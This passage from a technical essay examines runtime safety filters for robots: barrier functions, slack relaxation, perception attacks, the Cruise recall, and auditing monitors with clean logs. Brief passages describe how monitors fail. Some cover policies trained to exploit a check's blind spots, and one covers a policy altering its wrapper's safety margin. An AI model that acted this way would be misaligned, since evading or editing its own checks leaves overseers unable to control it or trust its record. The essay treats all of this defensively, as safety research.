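Kim tested in simulation how much this matters. A round robot crossed a 10 m by 10 m area with ten fixed obstacles, in 100 trials per setting. When the robot could change its velocity instantly, it never collided, even with a naive check of only whether it would be clear of obstacles at the next time step. A model of a three-jointed arm that followed every velocity command exactly didn't collide either. Such robots can always stop instantly, so almost any rule works, and a perfect record is little evidence that the filter is good.

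Kim then gave the robot inertia and limited its acceleration to 5 m/s². With the naive check, which now predicted two 0.01-second steps ahead, the robot collided in 87% to 93% of trials. The solver found a permitted command every time, so a log of solver failures would have been empty.

A barrier condition designed for robots with inertia worked much better, but only with cautious settings. In the table, the gain is the slope of $\alpha$.

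| Gain | Collisions, top speed 1 m/s | Collisions, top speed 2 m/s | No permitted command, top speed 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 1% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 1% |

With a gain of 3 and a top speed of 2 m/s, the solver always found a command, but the robot still collided in 31 of 100 trials. At least one of the theorem's assumptions therefore didn't hold. The filter acted in time steps rather than continuously, which may have contributed. Kim adds that the settings without collisions aren't proven safe either, because 100 successful trials don't rule out a failure in the next one.

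For robots that VLAs control, what matters most is how closely the motors follow commands. The distance-based barrier function in *LIBERO-Safety* has no term for speed. That simplification may be reasonable for a slow arm whose motors track commands closely, but it's a poor one for a heavy arm moving fast or a mobile robot like the cart.

A robot that can stop instantly can still be in a collision if people walk into it. In another of Kim's simulations, such a robot moved through a crowd of 20 moving obstacles in 500 episodes. It collided in 19.4% of them without a filter and in 10.8% with one. Training the policy with a penalty for breaking the barrier condition reduced the rates to 15.6% without the filter and 9.8% with it. A penalty makes a policy less likely to issue unsafe commands but doesn't rule them out. Kim attributes the collisions that remained with the filter to conflicts between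 barrier conditions and to the limits of acting in discrete steps of 0.1 seconds.

### When no command meets the rule

Safety constraints can conflict with each other or with the robot's physical limits. Suppose the cart must brake at 0.8 m/s² or more to avoid the wall, but someone is walking so close behind it that it may brake at no more than 0.5 m/s². The cart could satisfy either constraint alone, but no command satisfies both, so the optimisation problem is infeasible.

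For some robots, a designer can find such conflicts in advance. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for systems with linear equations of motion and linear safety functions. The tests identify regions where the filter always has a solution, and conflicts that no choice of gain can remove. The paper demonstrates the method on a cart-like system and an aircraft. A robot arm's equations of motion are generally not linear, so the tests don't apply to it directly.

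When there is no solution, the software still has to send something to the motors. It could hand over to a backup controller, but a common alternative is to let the optimisation loosen the safety condition. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns barrier functions from recorded data, does this with a slack variable $\delta$:

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\; \|u - u_{\text{ref}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) + \delta \ge 0.$$

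Here $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy's command, $u$ must stay within the motors' limits, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for using the slack $\delta$. A large enough $\delta$ satisfies the condition in any state, so the solver can always return "solved".

The slack loosens the safety condition but not the physical limits, as *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves for its own filter. This is sensible, because optimisation cannot improve a cart's brakes. But it means the filter can solve its optimisation problem and still issue an unsafe command. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) makes this point about a similar formulation, where the slack guarantees a solution but not a safe command.

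Slack can even cause a collision that the robot could have avoided. Suppose the cart is 4.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s, so that $h = 0$ and only full braking will stop it in time. The policy wants to keep the speed constant, so $u_{\text{ref}} = 0$. The condition then requires a slack of at least $3(1 + u)$, and the solver minimises

$$u^2 + 9\lambda(1 + u)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad u = -\frac{9\lambda}{1 + 9\lambda}.$$

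With $\lambda = 0.1$, the cart brakes at 0.47 m/s², less than half its maximum, and after that no command can prevent the collision. With $\lambda = 100$, it brakes at 0.999 m/s². If it keeps braking at that rate, it needs about 5 mm more room than it has, which a small safety margin would cover. A solver could avoid the problem altogether by first finding the smallest possible slack and only then considering the policy's command. Here the smallest slack is zero, so the cart would brake fully.

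Slack can stay small in practice. *V-OCBF* reports that it stayed close to zero in experiments, and attributes this to accounting for the motors' limits when learning the barrier function.

Slack also measures how far the filter relaxed the rule. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the size of the slack as a signal for supervising the controller. A wrapper could use it in its log by counting any slack above a small tolerance as a violation. The first entry would then appear when the cart was 4.5 m from the wall. If the wrapper recorded only solver failures, the log would still be empty when the cart hit the wall.

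Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, found that every filter algorithm they tested on a humanoid robot, including versions with slack, could allow a collision after legitimate task requests. In their main case study, the filter had already engaged but couldn't turn the arm away in time, so the failure wasn't completely silent. They don't know how common such failures are.

### A correct rule and a wrong map

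So far, the filter has had the cart's exact distance and speed. Or's warehouse robot has the opposite problem, because its rule for the stopping distance is correct but its map is out of date. The robot needs 0.95 m to stop and can rely on only 0.8 m of clearance. If the filter had that clearance figure, it would only need to slow the robot from 1.2 to 1.04 m/s, which would reduce the stopping distance to 0.8 m.

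But suppose the outdated map shows 3 m of free aisle when a pallet stands 0.8 m ahead. The filter calculates that the robot can travel another 2.05 m before it needs to intervene, so it passes the command unchanged and the robot hits the pallet at full speed. An instruction guard doesn't help, because the instruction "move to the target pallet" is harmless.

The barrier theorem's result about returning to the safe set doesn't help either, because the filter steers according to the estimated state, which is well inside the set.

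One remedy is to check every state that the robot might be in. If $\mathcal{U}_t$ is the set of possible states and rule $k$ holds when $c_k \le 0$, Or's conservative check permits an action $a_t$ only if

$$\max_{s \in \mathcal{U}_t}\; \max_k\; c_k(a_t, s) \le 0.$$

If the clearance could be anything from 0.8 m to 3 m, this check uses 0.8 m. But the check works only if the set $\mathcal{U}_t$ contains the true state, and a system that treats its map as current has no basis for including 0.8 m.

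If an attacker can falsify some of the sensors, the size of this set of possible states depends on how many other sensors there are. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) requires the barrier condition to hold in every state that fits the readings. Suppose each of the cart's sensors could determine its state over time on its own, and the attacker controls one. With three sensors, the two that haven't been falsified agree, which identifies the true state. With two, one may report 3 m and the other 5 m, and the filter needs a command that is safe in both cases. With only one, the reading doesn't narrow down the possible states, and there can be infinitely many.

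Calculating all the possible states becomes slow as the number of sensors grows. Tan and colleagues therefore directly calculate a cautious bound on the barrier condition, which is faster but can make the filter intervene more than necessary. Their method applies to linear systems and assumes that the attacker can't switch to different sensors during the run.

### Checking every state that fits an image

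The same problem is harder with camera images, because small changes to an image can greatly change a neural network's output. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents a filter for systems that use such a network to estimate their state. It assumes that an attacker can change each value in the image by at most $\epsilon$, so the original image must lie within a known range around the one the system receives.

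At each step, verification software calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output across all images in this range. GUARDIAN widens these bounds by the network's maximum error on unaltered images, which the designer has to establish after training. This gives a box of states, $B_t$, that contains the true state.

The filter also needs to know which states are recoverable. Before deployment, a program calculates a value function $V$ by treating control as a game against the worst possible disturbances. The value $V(x)$ is zero or positive exactly when some sequence of available commands can keep the system safe from $x$. This calculation includes the limits on the commands, so it avoids the mistake in the cart's naive rule. For a proposed command $u$, GUARDIAN then finds the worst value that could follow from any state in the box:

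$$\Phi(u) = \min_{s \in B_t}\; \min_{w \in W}\; V\big(F(s, u, w)\big),$$

where $w$ is a disturbance, $W$ is the set of possible disturbances, and $F(s, u, w)$ is the next state. If $\Phi$ is zero or positive, the command passes. Otherwise, GUARDIAN replaces it with the command that makes $\Phi$ as large as possible.

Rober and colleagues prove, by induction from one step to the next, that a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states. Apart from the bounds on the attack and the network's error, the theorem needs two assumptions:

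1. Near the edge of the recoverable set, the value function is smooth, and for any group of neighbouring states, pushing the control in one direction is safe for all of them. A designer can check this in advance.
2. The attack and the network's error are small enough that, whenever the filter intervenes, every state in the box is either safe for the next step under any command or belongs to one such group. The system has to check this while it runs.

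For example, suppose an aircraft is taxiing near the left edge of a runway, and some of the states in the box are already beyond it. Turning right as sharply as possible helps in all of them. The true state is recoverable, so some command keeps it recoverable, and the sharpest right turn is at least as good as that command. The aircraft is therefore safe even though $\Phi$ may be negative for every command. If the box included positions near both edges, some would require a right turn and others a left turn, and the proof would fail.

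Rober and colleagues work this out for a simple system that must stay between −1 and 1. The guarantee holds unless the box extends above 0.9899 at one end and below −0.9899 at the other.

The test of GUARDIAN used a simulated taxiing aircraft that moved at 5 m/s and had to stay within 10 m of the centreline. The network received 8 by 16 pixel images from a flight simulator. With $\epsilon = 0.021$, an attack drove the aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but the aircraft with GUARDIAN stayed on from the same starting point. At one point the box extended past the runway's edge, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn. Another 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the images also stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute, within the controller's 0.1-second interval.

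In another test, a simulated vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. A standard filter that trusted the estimate let the vehicle leave its permitted area, while GUARDIAN kept it inside in every run shown. The attack was more effective when most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, because the distances then gave less information about the vehicle's position across that diagonal. GUARDIAN's box grew in those places, so the filter became more cautious without any change to its settings.

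On a one-dimensional problem, GUARDIAN kept the system safe with both $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$. Three earlier barrier-function filters that allow for measurement error did less well. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, one let the system leave the safe set, and the other two were more conservative than GUARDIAN. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, one of the three could no longer find a solution at some steps.

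All of these tests were small simulations, and the method would be hard to apply to a household robot. The standard way to calculate $V$ divides the state space into a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, the aircraft's three dimensions need a million points. An arm with seven joints would need $10^{28}$, because each joint's position and speed are separate dimensions, making 14 in total. The theorem also covers only systems with a single control input, though some others, like the vehicle with the landmarks, can be split into single-input systems.

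The guarantee also holds only within its assumed bounds. If an attacker changes the image by more than $\epsilon$, or the runway looks unlike anything the designer used to establish the network's error, the box may not contain the true state. The box covers only what the network estimates. For the aircraft, that includes its position and heading relative to the runway but not another vehicle parked in its way.

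### The Cruise robotaxi

A system can also misread an event after something has gone wrong. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to Just Auto's *Cruise recalls all cars off the road*, the car then dragged the person.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traces the defect to the collision detection subsystem of its driverless software. It lists 950 affected units and estimates that all of them had the defect. After some collisions, the subsystem could make the car try to pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was, according to Cruise's description, which the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes. Cruise said this could happen when the car had hit someone who was lying or crouching in front of it. Cruise had paused its driverless fleet on 26 October,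 according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its driverless cars.

The defect concerned what the car's software did after a collision. The car did detect something, and this wasn't a failure of a barrier function, but it had the same structure as the warehouse robot's mistake. Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision, because a car that stops in traffic may cause another one. It's the wrong response when someone is lying under or in front of the car, so the software has to tell these situations apart before it moves the car.

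A check like GUARDIAN's would let the car pull over only if that were safe in every situation consistent with the sensor readings. If the readings couldn't rule out a person under the car, the car would have to stay still. But staying still can also be dangerous, especially on a fast road. So a designer can't choose one response for every collision in advance, and the car may need better sensors around and beneath it to choose correctly.

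## How can anyone find out whether a clean log is true?

When the warehouse robot hits the pallet, its log contains no violation because its rule checked the clearance on an outdated map. Counting log entries won't expose the mistake, because a rule that fails to detect a violation leaves no record of it.

Suppose a robot completes 1,000 runs, 50 of them do harm, and the wrapper flags none.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
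|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The log gives the totals in the last column, and because there are no flags, the other two cells in the first row must also be zero. The 50 and the 950 can't be worked out from the log, which would be identical if every run had been harmless or every run harmful. The wrapper's own violation rate is 0% even though its miss rate is 100%.

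A log with some flags has the same problem. If $H$ of $N$ runs are harmful, and the wrapper misses a share $m$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the expected number of flags is

$$(1 - m)H + f(N - H).$$

The log alone can't solve the equation, because it gives one number and the equation has three unknowns. If the number of flags halves after a software update, the robot may have become safer, or the wrapper may have become worse at detecting harm.

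Even the number of violations depends on how the wrapper counts them. *Alpha* (2026) tests robot arms controlled by language models by introducing faults. In one set of runs, a monitor recorded 124 violations from only two incidents, because it counted each incident again at every scan while it lasted.

### Checking the outcome separately

To fill in the missing cells, someone has to compare the flags with an independent check of the outcomes. Karne and Balaji got their leak rates this way, by comparing the guards' flags with the simulator's record of completed tasks. On a real robot, an instrument can sometimes measure the harm. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) treats force and pressure measurements at the point of contact as a separate kind of evidence from runtime monitoring. In the kettle case, a dummy hand with a temperature sensor would register the scald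 whatever rules the wrapper had.

The check needs its own source of information too. If the wrapper's camera doesn't capture the hand, a reviewer who watches only that camera's video won't see it.

A check of the log also has to include runs that the safety filter didn't flag. *SafeManip* (2026) is a benchmark whose monitor checks simulated robot runs against safety rules about sequences of events. To test the monitor, its developers ran it on recordings of people operating the robots successfully. A person reviewed all 81 violations it had flagged in these recordings, plus 19 cases it had passed, and agreed with the monitor every time. This is good evidence that its flags on such recordings are correct, but much weaker evidence about how many violations it misses. Even if the 19 cases were a random sample, up to about 15% of the passed cases could still be violations, at the 95% confidence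 level.

The monitor flagged 0.73% of the cases in these recordings. The paper describes this rate as reassuring, because people do sometimes bump into things and a rate of exactly zero would suggest that the monitor wasn't working. For the same reason, an empty log from a long period of real use is a reason to stage a hazard and see whether the wrapper reacts.

A robot that does nothing also produces a clean log. *MANIGUARD* (2026), another benchmark for robot arms, therefore separates out the runs in which the arm never touches a relevant object and calculates a violation rate for the rest. If the robot in the first table had touched a relevant object in only 200 of its 1,000 runs, and all the harm occurred in those 200, its harm rate would be 25% in those runs, compared with 5% overall.

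### What LabGuard measured

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrapper for laboratory robots based on written safety rules. A language model turns each rule, such as a ban on mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, into a structured record of the substances, the relevant actions, the condition to check and the response. A compiler converts the record into a monitor that can pass, modify or block each proposed action. All the tests took place in simulation, with a policy trained on demonstrations.

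In the main runs, which covered 14 tasks, LabGuard logged 0.2 to 0.6 violations per run and intervened in at most 0.42% of control steps. The robot's success rate was 0.6 to 13.4 percentage points higher with LabGuard on every task, though on the harder tasks it varied by around 10 points between random seeds. These results suggest that LabGuard doesn't make the robot worse at its tasks. They can't show how much harm it prevented, because LabGuard itself logged the violations and there is no matching count for the robot without it.

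Yang and colleagues made that comparison in only one experiment, a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour from a weak policy. They ran each configuration 30 times, then scored the recorded runs by the same method whether or not the robot had used the wrapper.

| | Without LabGuard | With LabGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Collisions per run | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Task success | 10% | 40% |

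According to the paper's appendix, the violation count comes from replaying each run through the same compiled-monitor checker. The paper calls this check independent of the safety layer, but it is independent only of whether LabGuard was switched on, not of LabGuard's rules. The drop from 2.8 to 0.6 is therefore good evidence that the wrapper reduced breaches of those rules in this task, but it doesn't show whether other harms fell. The collision count could be a better measure of outcomes if it came directly from the simulator's physics, but the paper doesn't explain how collisions were detected.

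Yang and colleagues measured misses more directly in another test. They wrote 70 hazardous scenarios and 30 safe ones, so they knew the right answer for each in advance, and replayed them through the monitors. LabGuard caught 41 of the hazards, missed 29, and raised false alarms in 7 of the safe scenarios. Monitors compiled from correctly labelled rules still missed 16 hazards because LabGuard had no type of monitor for them. For example, it could not track reactions that release heat. If one of these unmonitored hazards occurred during the pouring task, neither the live log nor the later rescoring would count it.

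The paper's main result is a reduction in unsafe events from 39.5% with monitors built with the original language model to 23.8% with monitors built with the finished LabGuard system. Both figures come from robots with wrappers, so the reduction doesn't measure the effect of adding one. In live runs, the safety layer also logs these events itself, so monitors that detected less could produce a lower figure.

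### Two monitors with the same blind spot

A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches harmful acts the first one misses. If the first misses a share $m_1$ of harmful acts, and the second misses a share $c$ of the acts the first missed, then a share $m_1 c$ of harmful acts gets past both.

Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful acts. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful acts get past both. If both use the same camera and miss a hand only when the kettle hides it, then $c = 1$ and 10% get past both. For the 16 hazards without a monitor type, LabGuard's rescoring is an example of the second case.

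Agreement between the monitors can't show which case applies, because two monitors that agree on every run may both be right or may both miss the same harms. An evaluator can estimate $c$ by staging hazards with known outcomes and counting how many of the first monitor's misses the second also misses. Giving the second monitor a different sensor and having a different team write its rules should reduce the overlap, but the evaluator has to test the monitors to learn by how much.

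### What different judges can certify

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, which it calls verifiers, and sorts them by the source of the judgement.

| Judge | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Whether the result was what people wanted, on any task | The outcome of every run at a reasonable cost, or a judgement free of human error |
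| Fixed rules or a proof | Whether a stated condition held, or must hold under stated assumptions | Whether the condition covers the harm, or whether the state estimate and physical model are correct |
| A trained model | A cheap estimate of the outcome across many runs and tasks | That it is equally accurate on data unlike its training and test data |
| Signals from the policy itself | Whether the behaviour looks unusual or uncertain by the policy's own measures | Whether the outcome was good, since a familiar-looking action can also fail |

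Across these groups, the survey finds that judgements become less credible as they become cheaper, faster and more frequent. A wrapper has to decide before the robot moves, so it usually can't wait for a person's judgement, but an auditor examining the run the next day has time to get one. It therefore makes sense to use slow, expensive judges on a sample of runs to find out how often the fast ones are wrong.

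The slow judge's errors also matter. Wan, Yue and colleagues note that studies usually treat human labels as correct and rarely report how often the people were wrong. Trained models can fail on cases that people find easy. In one study they cite, such models made errors like judging a failed attempt to open a drawer a success. In another, a single model's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded robot videos and world-model-generated videos of the same tasks. A testing tool called Provael reports its own error rate next to its results, which makes them easier to interpret. Its check for unsafe behaviour fired in 2 of 50 runs when nobody had attacked the robot.

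A check can also become less reliable when engineers train a policy to pass it. The training favours whatever scores well, including harmful behaviour that the check happens to miss. *No Free Checker* proposes scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of verifiers that played no part in it, and calculating

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}},$$

the improvement according to the panel divided by the improvement according to the check used in training. Suppose the wrapper flagged 100 of 1,000 runs before training and 20 afterwards, while the panel found harm in 100 and then 70. The ratio is 30/80, or about 0.38, so the panel confirms less than half of the apparent gain. Robotics researchers hadn't yet built a shared benchmark for this problem when the survey appeared. The panel also needs different blind spots from the wrapper, or it will confirm gains that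 aren't real.

### Requiring evidence of what was done

Some checks can happen during the run instead of in a later audit. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the software around an agent should block dangerous actions and refuse to accept a task as complete until there is evidence that the agent did it.

Evidence is hard if a fixed procedure can check it against something outside the agent, for example by rerunning a program's tests. The agent's statement that the tests passed is soft evidence. Ng and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 12 software agents and test systems. Eleven recorded the outputs of the agent's tools, but only two documented that they require evidence before accepting the work, and one of those two was a benchmark rather than a product.

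The cases come from software, but the idea also applies to a robot that has to turn off a stove. The robot could wait to report that it had finished cooking until a gas meter showed no flow.

This kind of check works less well for harm that nobody anticipated. A meter can confirm that the gas is off, but no single instrument can confirm that a robot hurt nobody and damaged nothing. Ng and colleagues also acknowledge that preventing a destructive act requires a separate check before it happens.

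They also propose protecting the record with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code computed from that entry and the previous code:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1}).$$

If someone later changes entry $e_i$, the codes from that point on no longer match. This makes tampering detectable but doesn't make the entries true. The warehouse robot's log would preserve the wrong clearance unchanged. Hard evidence can also be wrong, as Ng and colleagues concede about unreliable software tests, and a gas meter can get stuck at zero. Their argument for combining several checks depends on the checks being independent, so shared blind spots are a problem here as well.

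### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an auditor picks $n$ runs at random, checks each outcome independently of the wrapper, and finds no harm. If the true harm rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

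| Audited runs, none harmful | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

A small audit is enough to show that a log like the one in the first table is misleading. An auditor who checked 50 of those 1,000 runs at random would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the 50 harmful ones.

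Proving that harm is very rare takes far more work. If each run lasts ten minutes, one robot would need 57 years of continuous operation to complete three million runs. A thousand robots could do it in three weeks, but judging the outcomes at a minute per run would still take one person about 25 working years.

A household robot that does 50 tasks a day could cause harm every other day and still be within a bound of 1%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when agents may act without human approval, makes a similar point about accumulating risk. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions is 99.3%.

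The calculation also depends on how the auditor collects the runs:

- The auditor has to recognise the harm. If they notice only 80% of harmful runs, whatever the type of harm, a bound of 1% becomes 1.25%. If they can't detect one type of harm at all, the audit gives no bound for it.
- The runs have to be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may share a setup or an operator. In the extreme case where harm depends only on the kitchen, 300 runs in ten kitchens amount to ten observations, and up to 25.9% of kitchens could be dangerous.
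- The conditions have to match those of later use. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that a test with human supervision measures the failure rate under supervision, while an operator who plans to leave the agent alone needs the rate without it. The count also has to start again if an update could change how the robot or the wrapper behaves.

Staging hazards can reduce the number of runs needed. If a wrapper stops all of 300 staged hazards, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. If one ordinary run in 1,000 would cause harm without the wrapper, the harm rate with the wrapper is at most about one in 100,000. Establishing the same bound with ordinary runs alone would take about 300,000 of them.

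This shortcut requires a good estimate of how often hazards occur and staged hazards that resemble real ones. Whoever chooses the staged hazards can easily leave out the ones that matter. LabGuard's correctly labelled rules missed 23% of the 70 hazards that Yang and colleagues tested, but they would have caught every hazard if the test had included only the 54 for which LabGuard had a type of monitor.

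### What a report should contain

In *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposed benchmark for whether people can control robots and hold them accountable, one of the scoring principles is that "absence of governance failure is not governance success". Another is that a robot shouldn't get a good score by refusing everything. A report on a wrapper therefore needs several figures that a reader can compare:

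| What to report | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Misses | How many harmful acts the wrapper permitted, out of how many, and whether the hazards were staged or occurred naturally |
| False blocks | How many harmless acts it stopped, out of how many |
| Interventions | How often it changed or blocked a command, and whether the count is per step, per incident or per run |
| Task success | The rate with and without the wrapper, and how often the robot did too little to cause harm |
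| Delay | How long each check takes, and how long a human override takes to reach the robot |
| Judge of the outcome | Who or what decided whether harm occurred, which rules and sensors it shared with the wrapper, and its own error rate |

Each rate also needs the number of independent runs behind it, as Wan, Yue and colleagues recommend, so that readers can calculate the uncertainty. Qin and colleagues would also list the kinds of test the system took, because a high score on a few easy tests isn't comparable with the same score on the full set.

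Besides violation counts, LabGuard's paper reports success rates with and without the wrapper, interventions per step, and misses and false alarms on the staged hazards. In the pouring task, the average time per run rose from 24.1 to 27.4 seconds, but the paper doesn't separate the time spent on checks from changes in what the robot did. The most important detail for interpreting the violation counts is that the later check used the same monitors, which the paper reports in its appendix.

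## What would a sound replacement have to guarantee?

Finding no harm in 3,000 runs shows only that the harm rate is probably below 0.1%. A proof can also cover runs that nobody has tried, if its assumptions hold on the real robot. A safety proof for a wrapper that checks each command before it reaches the motors needs the seven conditions below. The forbidden set contains the states the designer counts as harm, such as a collision or a burned hand.

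| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Every motor command passes the check, and the policy can't alter the check | A second program moves the arm, and the wrapper never examines its commands |
| The forbidden set contains the harms that matter | A filter that forbids only contact lets the robot pour hot water on a hand |
| The set of possible states contains the true one | An outdated map shows 3 m of free aisle when a pallet stands 0.8 m ahead |
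| The predicted next states include the real one | The brakes are weaker on a wet floor than in the model, and the cart hits the wall |
| From every permitted state, a safe action remains available | The cart hasn't touched the wall yet but is moving too fast to stop |
| The decision arrives in time | The wrapper approves a path, and someone steps into it before the robot moves |
| Missing evidence leads to a fallback that is itself safe | The camera fails, the wrapper freezes the arm, and the kettle keeps pouring |

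### A check that nothing can bypass

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a malicious user might write a program that took control of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a remedy called a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a program, data or a device against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

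GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, failed these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with this confinement switched off. The operating system itself didn't meet the requirements as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it.

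A robot can have similar gaps. A hand-held controller, a maintenance port or a built-in routine that returns the arm to its home position may send commands to the motors without going through the wrapper. If the policy can run code on the wrapper's computer, it may be able to change a safety margin from 5 cm to zero. One remedy is to run the wrapper on separate hardware that has the only connection to the motors.

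The size requirement is hard to meet if the wrapper relies on a language model with billions of parameters. A distance check can be short enough to analyse. A designer could let the large model add restrictions to this check but never remove any, so that the model's mistakes cause false blocks instead of misses.

Anderson saw little chance of securing a computer by adding protection afterwards, as a wrapper does. A robot's designer has one advantage, because most of the robot's physical effects pass through its motors, where a single check can cover them. But the reference monitor also depends on working hardware. If a gripper loses power, it can drop the kettle even though the wrapper approved only safe commands.

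### Possible states and predictions

The wrapper needs sets of possible states and outcomes that are wide enough to include the true ones, like the box of states that GUARDIAN computes, rather than the exact state of the room or an exact prediction. If the cart's brakes deliver 1 m/s² on a dry floor and 0.8 m/s² on a wet one, a model that uses 0.8 m/s² covers both. At 3 m/s, the wrapper then has to allow 5.6 m for stopping instead of 4.5 m.

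The predictions also have to cover what happens between checks. An arm can be clear of a person's hand at two consecutive checks and still have hit the hand in between.

Proofs usually assume that the set of possible states is wide enough. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) presents a controller that keeps a fallback plan in case a monitor detects a perception fault. The controller is proven to always find its next plan until the monitor raises an alarm, provided that the monitor never misses a fault. An engineer who doubts the camera therefore also has to check whether the monitor is reliable.

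A wrapper can find some prediction errors by comparing each new measurement with what it predicted. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) derives monitors that do this while allowing for sensor errors and disturbances in the motors. If the measurement doesn't fit the model, a fallback controller takes over. The theorem guarantees safety after the fallback has brought the system back to an acceptable state, but it assumes that this recovery succeeds. If the monitor detects the cart's weak brakes only when the cart is already 4.5 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, the cart can't recover.

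### A safe action at every step

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment. The safe set is a part of the constraint set that the robot can stay in forever using the commands available to it. The cart 3 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s was in the constraint set but not the safe set.

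A wrapper that keeps the robot in the safe set has recursive feasibility, which means that if it can find a safe action now, it can also find one at the next step. One way to ensure this is to keep a complete escape plan. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that approves a command only if it can plan a path that starts with that command, obeys the constraints and ends in a set of states already known to be safe.

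Suppose the plan has 20 steps. After the robot carries out the first one, 19 remain, and a simple controller that keeps the robot in the final set can add another at the end. The wrapper therefore has a valid 20-step plan even if it can't compute a new one. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that the final set can be small and simple, because planning extends the region from which the robot can reach it. For the cart, the final set could contain only the states in which the cart stands still.

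The survey also describes a simpler method, model predictive shielding. The wrapper simulates the robot carrying out the policy's command and then switching to a fixed backup controller. If the backup controller couldn't keep the robot safe from there, the wrapper uses the backup controller immediately instead of the policy's command.

According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the safety theorem for such filters holds for any fallback, even a poor one, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will work. But a poor fallback makes the robot less useful. If the cart's backup controller brakes at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 9 m to stop from 3 m/s, so the wrapper has to intervene twice as far from the wall.

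Without recursive feasibility, the robot can get stuck in a state that isn't harmful yet but where no action passes the check. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the controller is allowed to take any action in such a state, so the paper can't give a safety bound there. Its proof assumes that the robot never reaches a stuck state from its starting state, and a designer who relies on the proof has to show this separately.

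Uncertainty about the state makes stuck states more likely, because the wrapper needs a single action that is safe in every state it can't rule out. An example is the taxiing aircraft that could be near either edge of the runway.

### Late decisions and missing evidence

A robot's body and surroundings keep changing while it computes, as the survey *Physical AI* notes, so a target that was right at the start can be out of date before the arm moves. Or's warehouse robot, moving at 1.2 m/s, travels 6 cm during a 50-millisecond check. It would travel 3.6 m during the three seconds that the larger judge in HazardArena needed.

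A wrapper can allow for a known delay by predicting further ahead, but the set of possible next states then grows. The wrapper also needs a rule for what to do when a check isn't finished by the deadline. If it has stored an escape plan, it can send the next action from that plan.

Stopping is usually a good fallback for an arm holding a sponge, but a humanoid stays upright by continually adjusting its joints. If the wrapper cuts the power, the legs can fold, and if it locks the joints in mid-stride, the robot can topple. If a 60 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 5 kg weight falling nearly 10 m. A safer fallback would be to finish the step, regain balance, crouch, and only then switch off the motors.

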